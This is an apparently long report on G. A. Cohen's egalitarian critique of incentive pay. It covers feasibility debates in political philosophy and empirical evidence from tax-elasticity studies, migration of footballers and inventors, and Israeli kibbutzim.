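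This objection is less convincing against the pay range above. The doctor's limit depends on how poor other people are, but she may accept any pay below it without thinking about them. Similarly, a driver has to slow down near a school but can choose any speed below the limit. Each doctor doesn't have to work out her own figure either, since a profession could do so once and publish a norm. The main difficulty for the egalitarian is to say how much extra weight people may give themselves. If the others have an income of $20,000, a weight of 2 justifies a seventh of the premium and a weight of 5 justifies all of it, and Cohen never said which weight is right. But it would be a coincidence if the limit matched the market wage, which depends on how scarce a skill is and how much other people will pay for it.

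Pleasants (2023), in *If You're an Egalitarian … So What?*, explains why Cohen's position can seem too demanding even with a prerogative. Someone committed to the difference principle has to consider it when she negotiates her salary, saves, invests and spends, and she could always do more. Pleasants answers that racial and gender equality also require more than obeying the law. He attributes much of the remaining discrimination to implicit bias, or attitudes people do not know they have, and suspects that most of Cohen's critics would accept a personal duty to work against it. A principle can evidently require continuing effort and still be sound. But following the difference principle could cost someone $40,000 a year, and treating job applicants fairly rarely costs that much.

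### Rich egalitarians in unjust societies

Cohen put a more uncomfortable question to people living now in the title of his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). A well-paid professor may vote for higher taxes on people like herself and still keep the money those taxes would have taken. Cohen rejected the excuse that one person's gift is too small to matter. He also considered whether giving would demand too much willpower or put givers at a disadvantage to their peers, but reached no firm conclusion.

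Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman argued in 2021 that the case against rich egalitarians is stronger than Cohen suggested. If egalitarianism is true, they wrote, rich egalitarians should give their extra wealth to the poor, to egalitarian campaigns or to the government. They compared keeping it to knowingly holding stolen goods. Pleasants objects that stolen goods belong to someone else, whereas a rich egalitarian only passes up a chance to act alone on a principle that few others accept. He also notes that if egalitarianism is true, rich people who reject it have the same obligation. Cohen had asked the narrower question of how egalitarians can reconcile their wealth with their own beliefs.

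According to Pleasants, well-off egalitarians can give up their belief in equality, give up the money, plead weakness of will, offer a justification or avoid the question. He thinks most philosophers have avoided it, and explains this by a conflict between belief and gut feeling. Visitors on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon know that it is safe and still feel in danger. In the same way, a philosopher can sincerely believe in equality and still recoil from what it would cost her family. This conflict may well explain why philosophers avoid the question, but Pleasants does not offer it as a defence of keeping the money.

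A personal prerogative offers a partial defence. By the same calculation as for the doctor, a professor on $100,000 could keep $60,000 if the money would otherwise go to people on $20,000. In an unjust society, the amount she may keep could be higher or lower. Where public schools and health care are bad, her family loses more when she gives money away, so she may keep more. But the poor are also poorer there, and each dollar does more for them, which lowers the amount she may keep.

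## Whether a principle of justice must be feasible

Suppose that talented people will never work as hard for an equal share as they do for high pay. Then outcome C, in which they work hard and everyone has 16 units of well-being, will never come about. Some philosophers would conclude that justice cannot require it. Others think that a society can be unjust in ways that it will never correct, or even in ways that nobody could correct. They disagree partly about whether facts about what people will or can do help determine what justice is.

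### Cohen's argument about facts and principles

In *Facts and Principles* (2003), G. A. Cohen argued that anyone who holds a principle because of a fact also relies on a principle that depends on no facts. Bertram sets out the premises in *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003). Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does. That explanation involves a more basic principle, which would still hold if the fact were false. If the more basic principle also rests on a fact, one can ask the same question again, but this cannot continue forever.

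Cohen's example was the duty to keep promises, but the same steps apply to pay. Someone might think that hospitals should pay surgeons more than cleaners because surgeons would otherwise operate less and poor patients would suffer. Presumably she takes that fact to support higher pay because she believes pay scales should do as much as possible for the worst off. She could still believe this if surgeons worked just as hard for a cleaner's wage, although she would no longer favour paying them more. If asked why the worst off should come first, she might mention another fact, such as that they lack things they badly need. But that fact matters only if meeting urgent needs is more important than adding to other people's comfort. If she has no further fact to support that belief, her reasoning ends in a principle that rests on no facts.

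In *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Ronzoni and Valentini report Cohen's two reasons for thinking the chain of principles must end. First, few people believe that there are infinitely many principles, each resting on another. Second, someone who could never finish explaining why she holds a principle would not know why she holds it.

Some readers compared Cohen's argument to a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise won't accept a conclusion until Achilles adds the rule of inference as a premise, then demands another rule for using that one, and so on without end. Cohen had already answered this objection. He asks why surgeons' behaviour is a reason to pay them more, and thinks that a good answer will always include a principle. He does not say that the argument for paying them more is invalid without an extra premise.

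Another worry is that the extra principle may explain nothing. Anyone who thinks "surgeons would operate less, so pay them more" can produce the fact-free principle "if surgeons would operate less, pay them more". *How Insensitive* objects that such a restatement is trivial, and that a real explanation needs a more general principle or an account of what is valuable given the facts. The surgeon example does involve a more general principle, so the objection doesn't apply to it. But the person in the example already cared about the worst off, and Cohen's argument doesn't show that she should.

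Equality, maximin and the prioritarian sum could each come at the end of such a chain, even though they all need facts to yield a recommendation. Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, distinguishes the facts a principle rests on from the facts it operates on. The rule against hitting people rests on the fact that hitting hurts, which is part of why hitting is wrong. The rule against hurting people only operates on that fact, since it forbids hitting only if hitting hurts. Maximin likewise operates on facts about which outcomes are available, without resting on any fact about what talented people will do.

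### Rules of regulation

Cohen therefore needed a further argument to show that incentive pay falls short of justice. He distinguished fundamental principles from rules of regulation, which a society adopts for their expected effects. When people decide on a tax law or a pay norm, they weigh justice alongside other values, such as efficiency and stability. They consult principles of justice when choosing these rules, but they do not adopt the principles themselves in this way.

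One of Cohen's examples is the British council tax, which sorts homes into bands by value. If two homes differ in value by a pound but fall on either side of a boundary, one owner pays noticeably more than the other. Within a band, everyone pays the same, even if one home is worth far more than another. A finer scale would be fairer but might cost too much to run. Cohen thinks the saving can justify using bands but cannot make them perfectly just.

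*Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009) points out that a principle can depend on facts without being a rule of regulation. The principle that people who need wheelchairs should receive extra money rests on facts about disability, but it may express only justice. A rule of regulation can also serve other values.

The lax difference principle fits this description if, as Cohen later held, inequality due to luck in talent is unjust even when everyone gains from it. In that case, a society that pays talented people more because they would otherwise produce less gives up some justice to improve people's welfare.

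A supporter of maximin can reject this classification. If justice consists in making the worst off as well off as possible, a society that moves from A to B gives up no justice, though she can still regret that C is unavailable. Cohen's reason for calling the lax principle a rule of regulation depends on his belief in equality, so it cannot support that belief.

Estlund makes a similar complaint about Cohen's wider case against Rawls. He agrees that people behind the veil of ignorance would care about efficiency and stability, but argues that Rawls can say justice is the right way of balancing such values, not one of the things to be balanced. Cohen replied that distributive justice is at least partly about how people's shares compare, so any concern with overall cost departs from justice in at least one way. Estlund compares this to arguing that pumpkin pie is in one way not a pie, because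 a pie has a crust and pumpkin does not.

Estlund gives more weight to a complaint that Cohen hinted at but never developed. Sometimes an arrangement is too expensive only because people are selfish or bigoted. If we then conclude that justice does not require it, we make what justice requires depend on their faults. This complaint applies to B if talented people hold out from greed, but not if they have good reasons for wanting more. A Rawlsian could answer that people behind the veil already assume that everyone will comply with the principles they choose, which rules out faults that are themselves unjust. But a surgeon who holds out for high pay complies with the lax reading of the difference principle and violates the strict one, so we cannot use this assumption to decide which reading is correct.

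### The constructivist reply

Rawls's theory is a form of constructivism, the view that principles of justice are valid because a suitable procedure would select them. The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance rely on general facts of economics and psychology, so if Cohen is right that fundamental principles do not depend on facts, the principles they choose cannot be fundamental.

Estlund shows that a Rawlsian has to change little in response to Cohen. A Rawlsian can say that the fundamental principle is that institutions should satisfy whatever principles people would choose behind the veil, given the facts. This principle does not rest on any fact about incentives, and it leaves the content of the difference principle unchanged, as Cohen accepted. His argument therefore corrects a claim about which principles are fundamental, but gives no reason to pay surgeons less.

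Cohen also argued that the procedure itself depends on a moral principle, because it treats people as free and equal. Ronzoni and Valentini reply that the final principle could instead be methodological. They propose that theorists should not assume more than anyone can plausibly claim to know. Nobody has conclusively proved or disproved that independent moral truths exist, so a theory of justice should not rest on them and should instead use a procedure that everyone has reason to accept.

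Ronzoni and Valentini imagine three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and the third wants equality. None of them can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that a dictator should decide, the others have no reason to agree unless the dictator knows more about the matter than they do. Ronzoni and Valentini conclude that these people have to treat one another as free and equal to justify anything to each other, whether or not they believe in equality as a moral ideal.

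The step from "I cannot prove my view" to "I must not impose it on you" is doubtful. Someone strong enough to impose her rules might admit that she could be wrong and still not care whether anyone else can accept them. Ronzoni and Valentini call this irrational, but it looks more like a moral wrong than an error of reasoning. If so, the chain of justification ends in a moral principle after all. Estlund expects that Cohen would have asked them why their way of constructing justifications has any moral significance.

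Even if the reply succeeds, it does not show that incentive pay is just. Ronzoni and Valentini expect different procedures to agree in extreme cases, such as a rule that allows torture for fun, and to disagree in others. The procedures would probably disagree about surgeons' pay. One that requires rules to be justifiable to everyone might even support Cohen's view, since his interpersonal test requires much the same of arguments for incentives.

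### Whether fact-free principles settle enough

Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, grants that some principles depend on no facts, but argues that they are too incomplete to guide judgements about real societies. Cohen believed in several basic values and had no general method for combining them. He accepted that "Discursively indefensible trade-offs are our fate". He argued that the council tax bands were unjust by comparing his intuitions about further cases with those of imagined opponents, not by deducing it from the general principle that those with the broadest backs should bear the greatest burdens. Rossi asks what a fundamental principle contributes if intuition has to settle every case.

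Cohen's later view is open to this charge. A is better than B on grounds of equality, but worse on grounds of welfare. Cohen would probably choose B, but his theory does not determine how much inequality a society should accept to raise its poorest members from 10 to 12.

Rossi thinks that anyone who wants fact-free principles has to rely on intuition in this way. The worked example suggests that the need for intuition depends more on how many basic values a theory has than on whether its principles are fact-free. Maximin rests on no facts and ranks all three outcomes with no further judgement, and so does the prioritarian sum once someone has chosen the function g. Choosing g does require intuition, but knowing how surgeons respond to pay would not help with that choice, so a theory that admitted more facts would face the same difficulty.

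### What "infeasible" can mean

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. Cohen thought this does not constrain fundamental principles. Someone who drops a demand only because it is impossible to meet still believes that people ought to meet it if they can, and that conditional principle does not depend on whether they can.

The critics Rossi discusses answer that possibility is at least a precondition, since a principle of respecting people's wills would be pointless if people had no wills. Cohen replied that a precondition is not a reason. The existence of wills is equally necessary for a principle of frustrating them, so it cannot count in favour of either principle. Similarly, surgeons' ability to work hard for equal pay is not a reason why they should.

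The word "can" also has several meanings. In *Three Feasibility Constraints on the Concept of Justice*, Chahboun (2016) distinguishes three limits that philosophers might place on justice. Each applies to what is possible in the best circumstances people can realistically hope for, and anyone who accepts one limit in the table must also accept those above it.

| Constraint | What justice cannot demand | Does C pass? |
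|---|---|---|
| Ability | What people would fail to do even if they tried and did not give up | Yes, unless high pay affects what talented people are able to do |
| Motivational | What human beings generally cannot bring themselves to do | It depends on the evidence about motivation |
| Institutional | What no coercive institution could make unwilling people do | Probably not |

C probably fails the institutional constraint because governments cannot see how hard people are able to work. Chahboun's own example is a rule that everyone should give some weight to other people's interests in everyday decisions. People could bring themselves to follow a moderate version of the rule, but no institution could keep track of all their decisions. Cohen's egalitarian ethos has the same problem.

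Chahboun provisionally defends the idea, which may seem odd, that one person's duties should depend on what others can force her to do. The defence starts from shared duties. If two people ought to move a dining table and one refuses to lift, the other can only drag her own end around. Perhaps a shared duty binds individuals only when they have some assurance that others will do their part, and coercive institutions can provide that assurance. But a published pay norm, like the doctors' £20,000 limit, could provide it without force.

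A government's inability to make people do something also doesn't show that they can't do it. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund (2014) gives the example of a teenager who spends so long at the mirror that his parents can never get him to school on time. The school isn't demanding the impossible, because it addresses its demand to the boy, who could easily be on time.

It can be hard to tell when someone is truly unable to act. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* describes a champion swimmer who could save a drowning person if he tried, but whose phobia of jellyfish is so strong that he cannot bring himself to enter the water. It seems wrong to many people to say that he ought to attempt the rescue. Southwood's *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction* discusses Estlund's character Messy Bill, who dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to dispose of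 it properly. Bill's selfishness may stop him as reliably as the phobia stops the swimmer, but it does not seem to excuse him. The motivational constraint therefore protects talented people only if their motivation is more like the swimmer's phobia than Bill's selfishness.

### Injustice that nobody can remedy

Anca Gheaus argued in 2013 that an outcome can be unjust even if nobody could do anything about it. She thinks the statement "justice requires equality" combines an evaluative claim, that a situation has to be equal in order to be just, with an action-guiding claim, that someone ought to make it equal. Suppose an unavoidable natural disaster leaves some people much worse off than others through no fault of their own. The evaluative claim can still be true even though the action-guiding claim is false.

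Wiens (2013), in *‘Going Evaluative’ To Save Justice From Feasibility*, replies that this gives up too much in order to separate justice from feasibility. If "unjust" is a purely evaluative word, calling an outcome unjust does not yet imply that anybody should do anything. People who believe that "ought" implies "can" may agree that the results of the disaster are unfair and deeply regrettable, and deny only that anyone has a duty to do the impossible. Gheaus adds that people may have a duty to try to make a remedy possible. Wiens does not object to this duty, but points out that it, too, applies only if they can try.

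In the evaluative sense, B is unjust if the correct principle ranks C above it, regardless of what talented people are willing to do. Whether B is less unjust than A depends on the principle. Maximin and prioritarianism both rank B above A. On Cohen's later view, only B contains unjust inequality, so a government that chooses B over A makes society less just in order to make everyone better off.

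Wiens's objection has less force against a criticism of B than against Gheaus's claim about the disaster. Nobody could have prevented the disaster, but talented people together could turn B into C by accepting an equal share and still working as hard as they do now. If they can do this, the action-guiding sense of justice can also apply to them. The remaining question is whether their unwillingness cancels the duty.

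### When people will not do what they could

Estlund thinks that people's unwillingness to do something does not release them from a requirement of justice to do it. He is virtually certain never to dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, but he easily could. So the low probability that people will do something does not show that they are unable to do it, and a theory of justice is not mistaken just because people will never live up to it.

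He adds that a duty to do two things together does not always include a duty to do one of them alone. A surgeon ought to make an incision and sew it up, but she ought not to make it if she is not going to sew it up. Similarly, it may be that a society ought to pay people equally and that its talented members ought to work hard. If they will not work hard, B is the right policy for that unjust society, because imposing equal pay would result in A.

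This conclusion assumes that justice requires C, which Estlund does not try to show. He allows that a standard can be false because it demands too much sacrifice, even if people could meet it. C does not seem to demand too much, since talented people are better off there than in A even after counting the burden of their work.

Estlund's later work, which Southwood discusses, also allows that a society can be unjust even though none of its members has done wrong. The government ought to pay people equally if enough talented people will work hard, and each of them ought to work hard if the government pays equally and enough others do the same. If neither side acts, neither has broken its conditional duty, but both still ought to have acted. This may accurately describe B if most surgeons hold out for high pay only because everyone else does.

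Southwood finds a difficulty in Estlund's position. Estlund accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that inability cancels a duty, but denies that unwillingness does. Southwood imagines that Bill, who is unwilling to dispose of his rubbish properly, has programmed a powerful robot to stop him if he ever tries. Bill is now unable to do it, but excusing him would be just as lenient as when he was merely unwilling. Similarly, if a surgeon's reluctance to practise for an ordinary wage does not excuse her, she should not be excused because she then buys a house so expensive that she cannot afford to.

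Southwood suggests that feasibility limits some uses of a moral claim but not others. A claim that demands the infeasible is useless to someone deciding what to do, but other people may still use it to criticise those who fall short. "Bring about C" is a useless instruction for a finance minister choosing a tax rate, because no rate would achieve it. But a cleaner can still tell the surgeons that they ought to work as hard for an equal share, and the surgeon with the mortgage cannot dismiss this as unrealistic.

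Southwood also thinks it may be reasonable to recommend something that people will certainly not do, as long as the recommendation includes a fallback. One might tell Bill to take his rubbish out or, failing that, to pay someone to clean up after him. Similarly, one could advise talented people to work hard for an equal share or, if they refuse, at least to take the higher pay and work, so that the worst off have 12 rather than 10. On this view, talented people should settle for B if they will not do what they ought to do.

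### Constraints that change over time

So far this report has treated the unwillingness of talented people as fixed. Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, from soft ones, such as political culture and economic institutions. People can often change soft constraints, which make success less likely without ruling it out, so feasibility is a matter of degree. Workers planning a strike may want a 20 per cent pay rise but ask for 10, because they are much more likely to get it. Poor workers have good reason to be cautious in this way, though the larger demand may be worth the risk for those who are comfortable.

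Surgeons' pay expectations look like a soft constraint. Gilabert argues that people can have what he calls dynamic duties to weaken soft constraints that stand in the way of justice. A government at B might owe its citizens reforms like the free medical training considered earlier, which could lead future surgeons to accept lower pay. A ranking that ignores feasibility is useful here, because a society that dropped C from its list of options would have no reason to look for ways to reach it. The ranking also affects how people should behave in the meantime. Gilabert thinks better-off people should show some humility towards those who have less, since the gap may be due only to luck.

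People can be wrong to judge something infeasible. Southwood points out that they often call a proposal infeasible because it is unlikely, because they think it wrong, or because they have confused it with a different proposal. They may dismiss a carbon-neutral economy, for example, after considering only one without higher petrol prices. Similarly, someone who says that equal pay could never work may mean that it could not work next year, with the present number of surgeons and their existing debts.

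### Prioritarian rankings and prioritarian duties

The prioritarian ranking puts C above B whether or not C is feasible, but a government that acts on this ranking may fail to reach C. Suppose a government at B is considering equal pay, which leads to C if talented people keep working hard and to A if they ease off. The table shows how likely their cooperation has to be before equal pay is worth the risk. In the trial, the government learns the result after a year, then either keeps C for twenty years in total or returns to B with no further loss. Each year counts equally.

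| What the government maximises | Permanent change | One-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Expected well-being of the worst off | 33% | 2% |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 93% | 40% |
| Expected sum of square roots | 96% | 56% |

C ranks first on all three objectives, but they lead to different decisions about whether to try it. The worst off get four more units than under B if the attempt succeeds and two fewer if it fails, so a permanent change is worth trying if the chance of cooperation is at least one in three. On the prioritarian formulas, C is only slightly better than B, because the talented person's loss cancels most of the worse-off person's gain, while A is much worse than B, because both people lose. A prioritarian government could therefore be 90 per cent sure that talented people would cooperate and still be right to keep B. A government that judged each policy only by its worst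 possible result, as the maximin rule for uncertain choices requires, would never take the risk.

The trial column shows why it matters whether a constraint can change and whether a government can reverse its decision. If the losses from a failed experiment last only one year, even a prioritarian who uses square roots should try equal pay when the chance of success is slightly above one half. The case for a trial would be weaker if surgeons emigrated during it and did not come back.

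Unlike the government, a surgeon deciding what pay to ask for cannot treat her own unwillingness to work for less simply as a fact to predict. But she sometimes has to take account of her weaknesses. Estlund discusses an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a manuscript and knows that he would not finish on time. He is right to decline, although he ought to have accepted and done the work. Similarly, if the surgeon knows that she would come to resent a low salary and leave medicine within a year, taking the higher one may be better for her patients, but she cannot then claim that justice required nothing more of her.

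## How people respond to taxes and equal pay

Cohen could not prove that talented people are able to work as hard for less money. Samuel Scheffler asked egalitarians for "the rudiments of a serious psychology of egalitarianism", a realistic account of what would motivate people to work hard without unequal pay. Cohen agreed that they should provide one. It would have to show that a society whose members believe in equality and act on that belief can sustain itself. He thought such societies seemed possible on a small scale but were undoubtedly difficult on a large one.

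Cohen had suggested that the wish to do well or to impress others could motivate people in place of money. One objection is that inequality of status might then simply replace inequality of income. Cohen replied that unequal incomes already produce unequal status. He also thought that status raises different issues, because nobody can redistribute it as they can money, and because his own complaint was that some people lead needlessly hard lives. In 1981 the political theorist Joseph Carens had described an economy in which people aim for the highest salary they can earn, because they see that as their contribution to society, and taxes then leave everyone with the same income.

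### How taxable income responds

Economists know much more about how people respond to ordinary tax changes than about how they respond to equal pay. Most studies of tax changes use a reform that changed some people's tax rates more than others', and compare how their incomes changed, typically over three years. In a progressive system, people who earn more move into higher tax bands, so income affects tax rates as well as being affected by them. Researchers deal with this by calculating how each person's rate would have changed if her income had stayed the same.

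Changes in income unrelated to tax are harder to allow for. A consultant who has an exceptional year will probably earn less the next, and if the government raises the top rate in between, the fall looks like a response to the tax. If top incomes are already growing when a government cuts the top rate, the growth looks like a response to the cut. Lawson's figures for the top 5 per cent of taxpayers had the same weakness.

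*The Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Neisser 2021) collected 1,720 estimates, from 61 studies, of e, the elasticity in the formula for the top tax rate. The estimates averaged 0.287 for income before deductions, such as pension contributions, and 0.403 for income after them. The after-deduction figure is higher because people can respond to a tax rise by claiming more deductions without working any less. The before-deduction figure is closer to a measure of real work, but it still includes tax evasion and can include changes in timing, such as when an executive postpones a bonus until after a tax cut.

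These averages combine methods that give very different results. The most common method makes a simple adjustment for each person's past income. Giving more weight to precise estimates, Neisser calculated that this method yields 0.073 before deductions and 0.445 after. A more elaborate adjustment, which separates lasting income from temporary ups and downs, lowers the second figure to 0.074. Neisser thinks it is still unclear which adjustment is right.

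The table shows the top tax rate that would collect the most revenue under each estimate, assuming a = 1.5. Here, a measures how thin the top tail of the income distribution is.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Best top rate under maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, before deductions | 0.287 | 70% |
| Simple average, after deductions | 0.403 | 62% |
| Most common method, before deductions | 0.073 | 90% |
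| Most common method, after deductions | 0.445 | 60% |
| More elaborate adjustment, after deductions | 0.074 | 90% |
| Highest of Neisser's method averages, after deductions | 0.827 | 45% |

One statistical choice therefore moves the best top rate from 60 to 90 per cent. Only the highest estimate comes close to supporting Lawson's 40 per cent. It would support that rate if Britain's top tail was thinner than America's, because the best rate falls to 38 per cent when a is 2.

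The estimates cover taxpayers in general, while the formula uses the elasticity for top earners. Neisser found that, for income after deductions, studies that give high earners more weight find smaller elasticities. Economists usually expect high earners to respond more, because they have more ways to adjust their incomes. She does not treat her finding as conclusive, because weighting people by income can itself distort the results.

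It is also uncertain how much of the response is avoidance. With the most common method, deductions seem to account for about five-sixths of it. With the more elaborate adjustment, the elasticity of income after deductions is about as low as most estimates for income before deductions, so avoidance can account for little of the response. But once Neisser allows for differences in method, income before deductions responds only slightly, with average elasticities between 0.053 and 0.120.

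Lawson's tax cut let top earners keep 60 pence of each extra pound instead of 40. With an elasticity of 0.073, they would earn about 3 per cent more before deductions. If all of that came from longer hours, a surgeon working 50 hours a week would work about an hour and a half more a week. Cohen imagined a much larger response to a tax rise, with high earners going home at five instead of six.

Some of the published estimates may also be misleading. Neisser found signs that researchers tend to report results that are statistically significant or match earlier work. Unusually many estimates lie between 0 and 0.4, and 0.4 was the main result of an influential 2002 study. For income before deductions, this selective reporting pushes the published figures upwards, so the real response may be even smaller than they suggest. The data are also old, dating on average from the mid-1990s.

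In a summary for Austaxpolicy, Neisser warns that the elasticity is not a structural parameter, a fixed feature of how people behave. Elasticities before deductions are lower in countries where employers and banks report more of people's income directly to the tax authorities. Elasticities after deductions tend to be higher where the richest people receive a larger share of national income. This second pattern may be partly spurious, because researchers may mistake a widening of the income distribution caused by earlier tax cuts for a response to the latest reform. Either way, if a government uses an elasticity measured in another country, its estimate may include the effects of that country's tax laws.

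### Moving abroad

Someone who emigrates usually disappears from her country's tax records, so these studies provide little evidence on Lawson's fear that high taxes drive talented people away. In *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars* (2013), Kleven, Landais and Saez studied professional footballers in 14 European countries from 1985 onwards, who are easy to follow because their employers and nationalities are public. Several countries also introduced special tax rates for foreigners, so the researchers could compare players who faced different taxes in the same league. When the share of pay that players kept after tax rose by 1 per cent, the number of foreign players rose by about 1 per cent and the number of home players by about 0.15 per cent. A country that cut its tax on players from 50 to 40 per cent would therefore have about 20 per cent more foreign players but only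 about 3 per cent more home players.

Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found a similar contrast in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016). They used patent records from 1977 onwards to compare highly successful inventors with less successful ones, who are less affected by changes in top tax rates. The elasticity was again about 1 for foreign inventors, but only about 0.03 for inventors in their home country. Inventors who worked for multinational companies responded more, perhaps because they could move without changing employer.

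So tax rates can strongly influence where mobile people go, but most people stay in their own country. A government that wants to attract foreign engineers has more reason to worry about its top tax rate than one that wants to keep the engineers it has. Footballers may respond more than most high earners because their careers are short and they do the same job in every country.

Migration studies also bear on Cohen's argument because someone who leaves to pay less tax usually goes on doing the same work. A striker who moves from Copenhagen to Madrid may have good reasons for going, but he could still play in Copenhagen. Cohen noticed that British academics who argued for higher salaries often avoided discussing their own reasons. Even those inclined to leave would say "Academics will go abroad" rather than "We'll go abroad".

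### Equal sharing on the kibbutz

The tax changes in these studies are small compared with a move to equal pay. The Israeli kibbutzim come closer to equal pay. Jewish settlers founded the first of these communities in 1910, and by about 2010 there were 268, with 120,000 members in total. For most of their history, members owned property in common and received equal allowances whatever work they did. About a quarter of members worked for outside employers and handed over their whole salaries, much as people do in Carens's economy. Members were free to leave.

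Kibbutzim had an average of about 440 members, so a member who earned more in effect kept less than a quarter of one per cent of the extra. If an elasticity of 0.287 applied even at that level, members would earn less than a fifth of what they would earn if they kept everything. Yet in each of four censuses between 1961 and 1995, working kibbutz members reported longer weekly hours than other Jewish workers, both urban and rural. Standard elasticities do not describe how people behave when a community replaces pay with other motives.

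Some of those motives were less attractive than Cohen's egalitarian ethos. Members worked alongside their neighbours and ate with them in a communal dining hall, where gossip travelled fast. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that nobody said a word to a man who had shirked, but the atmosphere around him at dinner made him leave the next morning. Kibbutzim also gave members who contributed a lot a turn in leading positions, which brought prestige but no money. This supports Cohen's suggestion that the wish for admiration can replace pay, at least in communities small enough for everyone to know who deserves admiration.

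Keeping the most productive members was harder. Of 1,577 people in census records who lived in kibbutzim in 1983, 343 (22 per cent) had left by 1995. People with more education and more skilled jobs were more likely to leave. The same was true in other rural areas, but the difference was larger in kibbutzim. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) also found that productive members were the most likely to leave. Only 90 of the 16,789 people in the census sample who lived elsewhere in 1983 had joined a kibbutz by 1995, and they had earned about 20 per cent less than those who did not join. Kibbutzim screened applicants, and without screening, even more people with low earnings would probably have joined.

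Overall, people left kibbutzim less often than they left other rural areas, but that doesn't prove they were committed to equality. Members who left gave up their claim on the community's assets and had no house or savings of their own. According to *The Limits of Equality*, richer kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept a higher degree of equality, because leaving a rich community meant giving up more. For many years kibbutzim did not let members go to college, and later they allowed useful subjects such as agronomy but not law, which members could more easily have practised elsewhere. These rules protected equality partly by limiting members' freedom to choose an occupation, a freedom Cohen wanted to preserve.

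### What changed when kibbutzim introduced unequal pay

In the late 1980s many kibbutzim fell into debt, and in the 1990s a technology boom raised the salaries that skilled members could earn elsewhere. From the late 1990s most kibbutzim introduced pay based on market wages, and by 2004 only about 15 per cent still shared equally. A Cato Institute research brief compares the reform to a cut in income tax from 100 per cent to marginal rates of 20 to 50 per cent. The reformed kibbutzim used their internal tax to guarantee a minimum income for older members and very low earners.

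Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior*, used about 14,600 survey responses from 240 kibbutzim between 1993 and 2011. Kibbutzim reformed at different times, which let the researchers compare members of kibbutzim that had already reformed with members of those that had not yet. After the reform, members reported higher living standards and a better work ethic.

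This fits a 2005 survey, in which people in fully equal kibbutzim rated their community's work ethic lower than people in kibbutzim with unequal pay did, even when their communities were about equally wealthy. Together with the long hours, these results suggest that social pressure kept people at work but did less to make them work well. Colleagues can easily see when someone leaves early, but not whether she is giving a difficult problem her full attention. This matters for Cohen's argument because the work of surgeons and engineers is especially hard for outsiders to judge. Still, both surveys recorded members' opinions about work ethic, which may not match what they produced.

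Pay reform also affected education, an effect that studies of taxable income over three years largely miss. Once pay depended on skill, high-school students in kibbutzim got better grades and were less likely to drop out. *The Effect of Changes in the Skill Premium on College Degree Attainment* (Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev) found a large increase in the chance of completing a bachelor's degree, especially in science and technology. The long-run cost of equal pay may therefore be greater than short-run elasticities suggest. But kibbutzim had restricted higher education to discourage people from leaving, so equal pay might not have the same effect in a country with free universities.

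A supporter of maximin needs to know what happened to the poorest members. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that older and less educated members fell behind others but may not have become poorer in absolute terms. These members also came to support market pay, although they stood to lose the most relative to others. If living standards rose for everyone, the reform was a move from outcome A to outcome B in the earlier example. But it is a conjecture that the poorest became no poorer, and they may instead have supported the reform because many knew that their children favoured it and might leave without it.

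Abramitzky and colleagues found that pay reform increased kibbutz members' support for unequal wages and reduced their support for common ownership of the means of production. But it also increased support for helping weaker members, and did not weaken belief in the principle "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs". Some of the change began about two years before a kibbutz adopted the reform, when members were usually already debating it, but attitudes changed further afterwards. This supports Joshua Cohen's argument that institutions help form people's views about fair pay. An elasticity measured after years of unequal pay may therefore partly reflect attitudes that unequal pay helped create.

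Greed was not the only reason kibbutz members wanted unequal pay. One member called his kibbutz a "paradise for parasites", and another said it was unfair that people could work hard and get nothing while others did not work hard. These members were unwilling to work on equal terms partly because they thought others had already broken those terms. If Andrew Lister is right that some duties of justice depend on reciprocity, they may have had no duty to go on supporting colleagues who shirked.

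### Whether the kibbutz answers Scheffler

Kibbutzim combined equal pay with hard work for several decades, so some people can work hard without unequal pay. But Cohen also wanted to know whether an egalitarian society could last across generations, and kibbutzim did less well at this. They raised children together in communal houses and taught them to value cooperation above competition, but each generation was less committed to the ideology than the one before. Unlike the founders, their grandchildren had not chosen this way of life.

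Ideology and finances both affected whether kibbutzim kept equal sharing under pressure. Kibbutzim in the more strongly socialist of the two main movements were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep it than those in the other. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, and those in the worst financial trouble were the most likely to give it up. Human nature alone therefore does not explain why equality failed, but supporters of equality do have to explain how an egalitarian ethos could survive hard times and better offers elsewhere.

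The kibbutz was in some ways an easier test of equal pay than a whole country. Its founders were volunteers of similar age and abilities, and later applicants had to live there for a year or two before members voted on admitting them. A country cannot select its citizens this way, and they cannot watch one another as kibbutz members could at shared meals. But the test was also harder in one way, because talented people outside the kibbutz did not accept equal pay. A kibbutz engineer in the 1990s could see engineers in Tel Aviv earning far more, and could join them without leaving the country. In an egalitarian country she would have to emigrate to earn more, and the migration studies suggest that few people do that for tax reasons alone.

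### Pay and morale

Unequal pay can also reduce effort. Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, ran a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India. They randomly assigned teams to receive either the same daily wage for every member or different wages based on each member's initial productivity. When workers could not easily observe their colleagues' output, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. Workers lost a day's wages when they stayed away, so unequal pay led some to act against their own financial interest. It also made colleagues worse at cooperating when cooperation would have benefited them.

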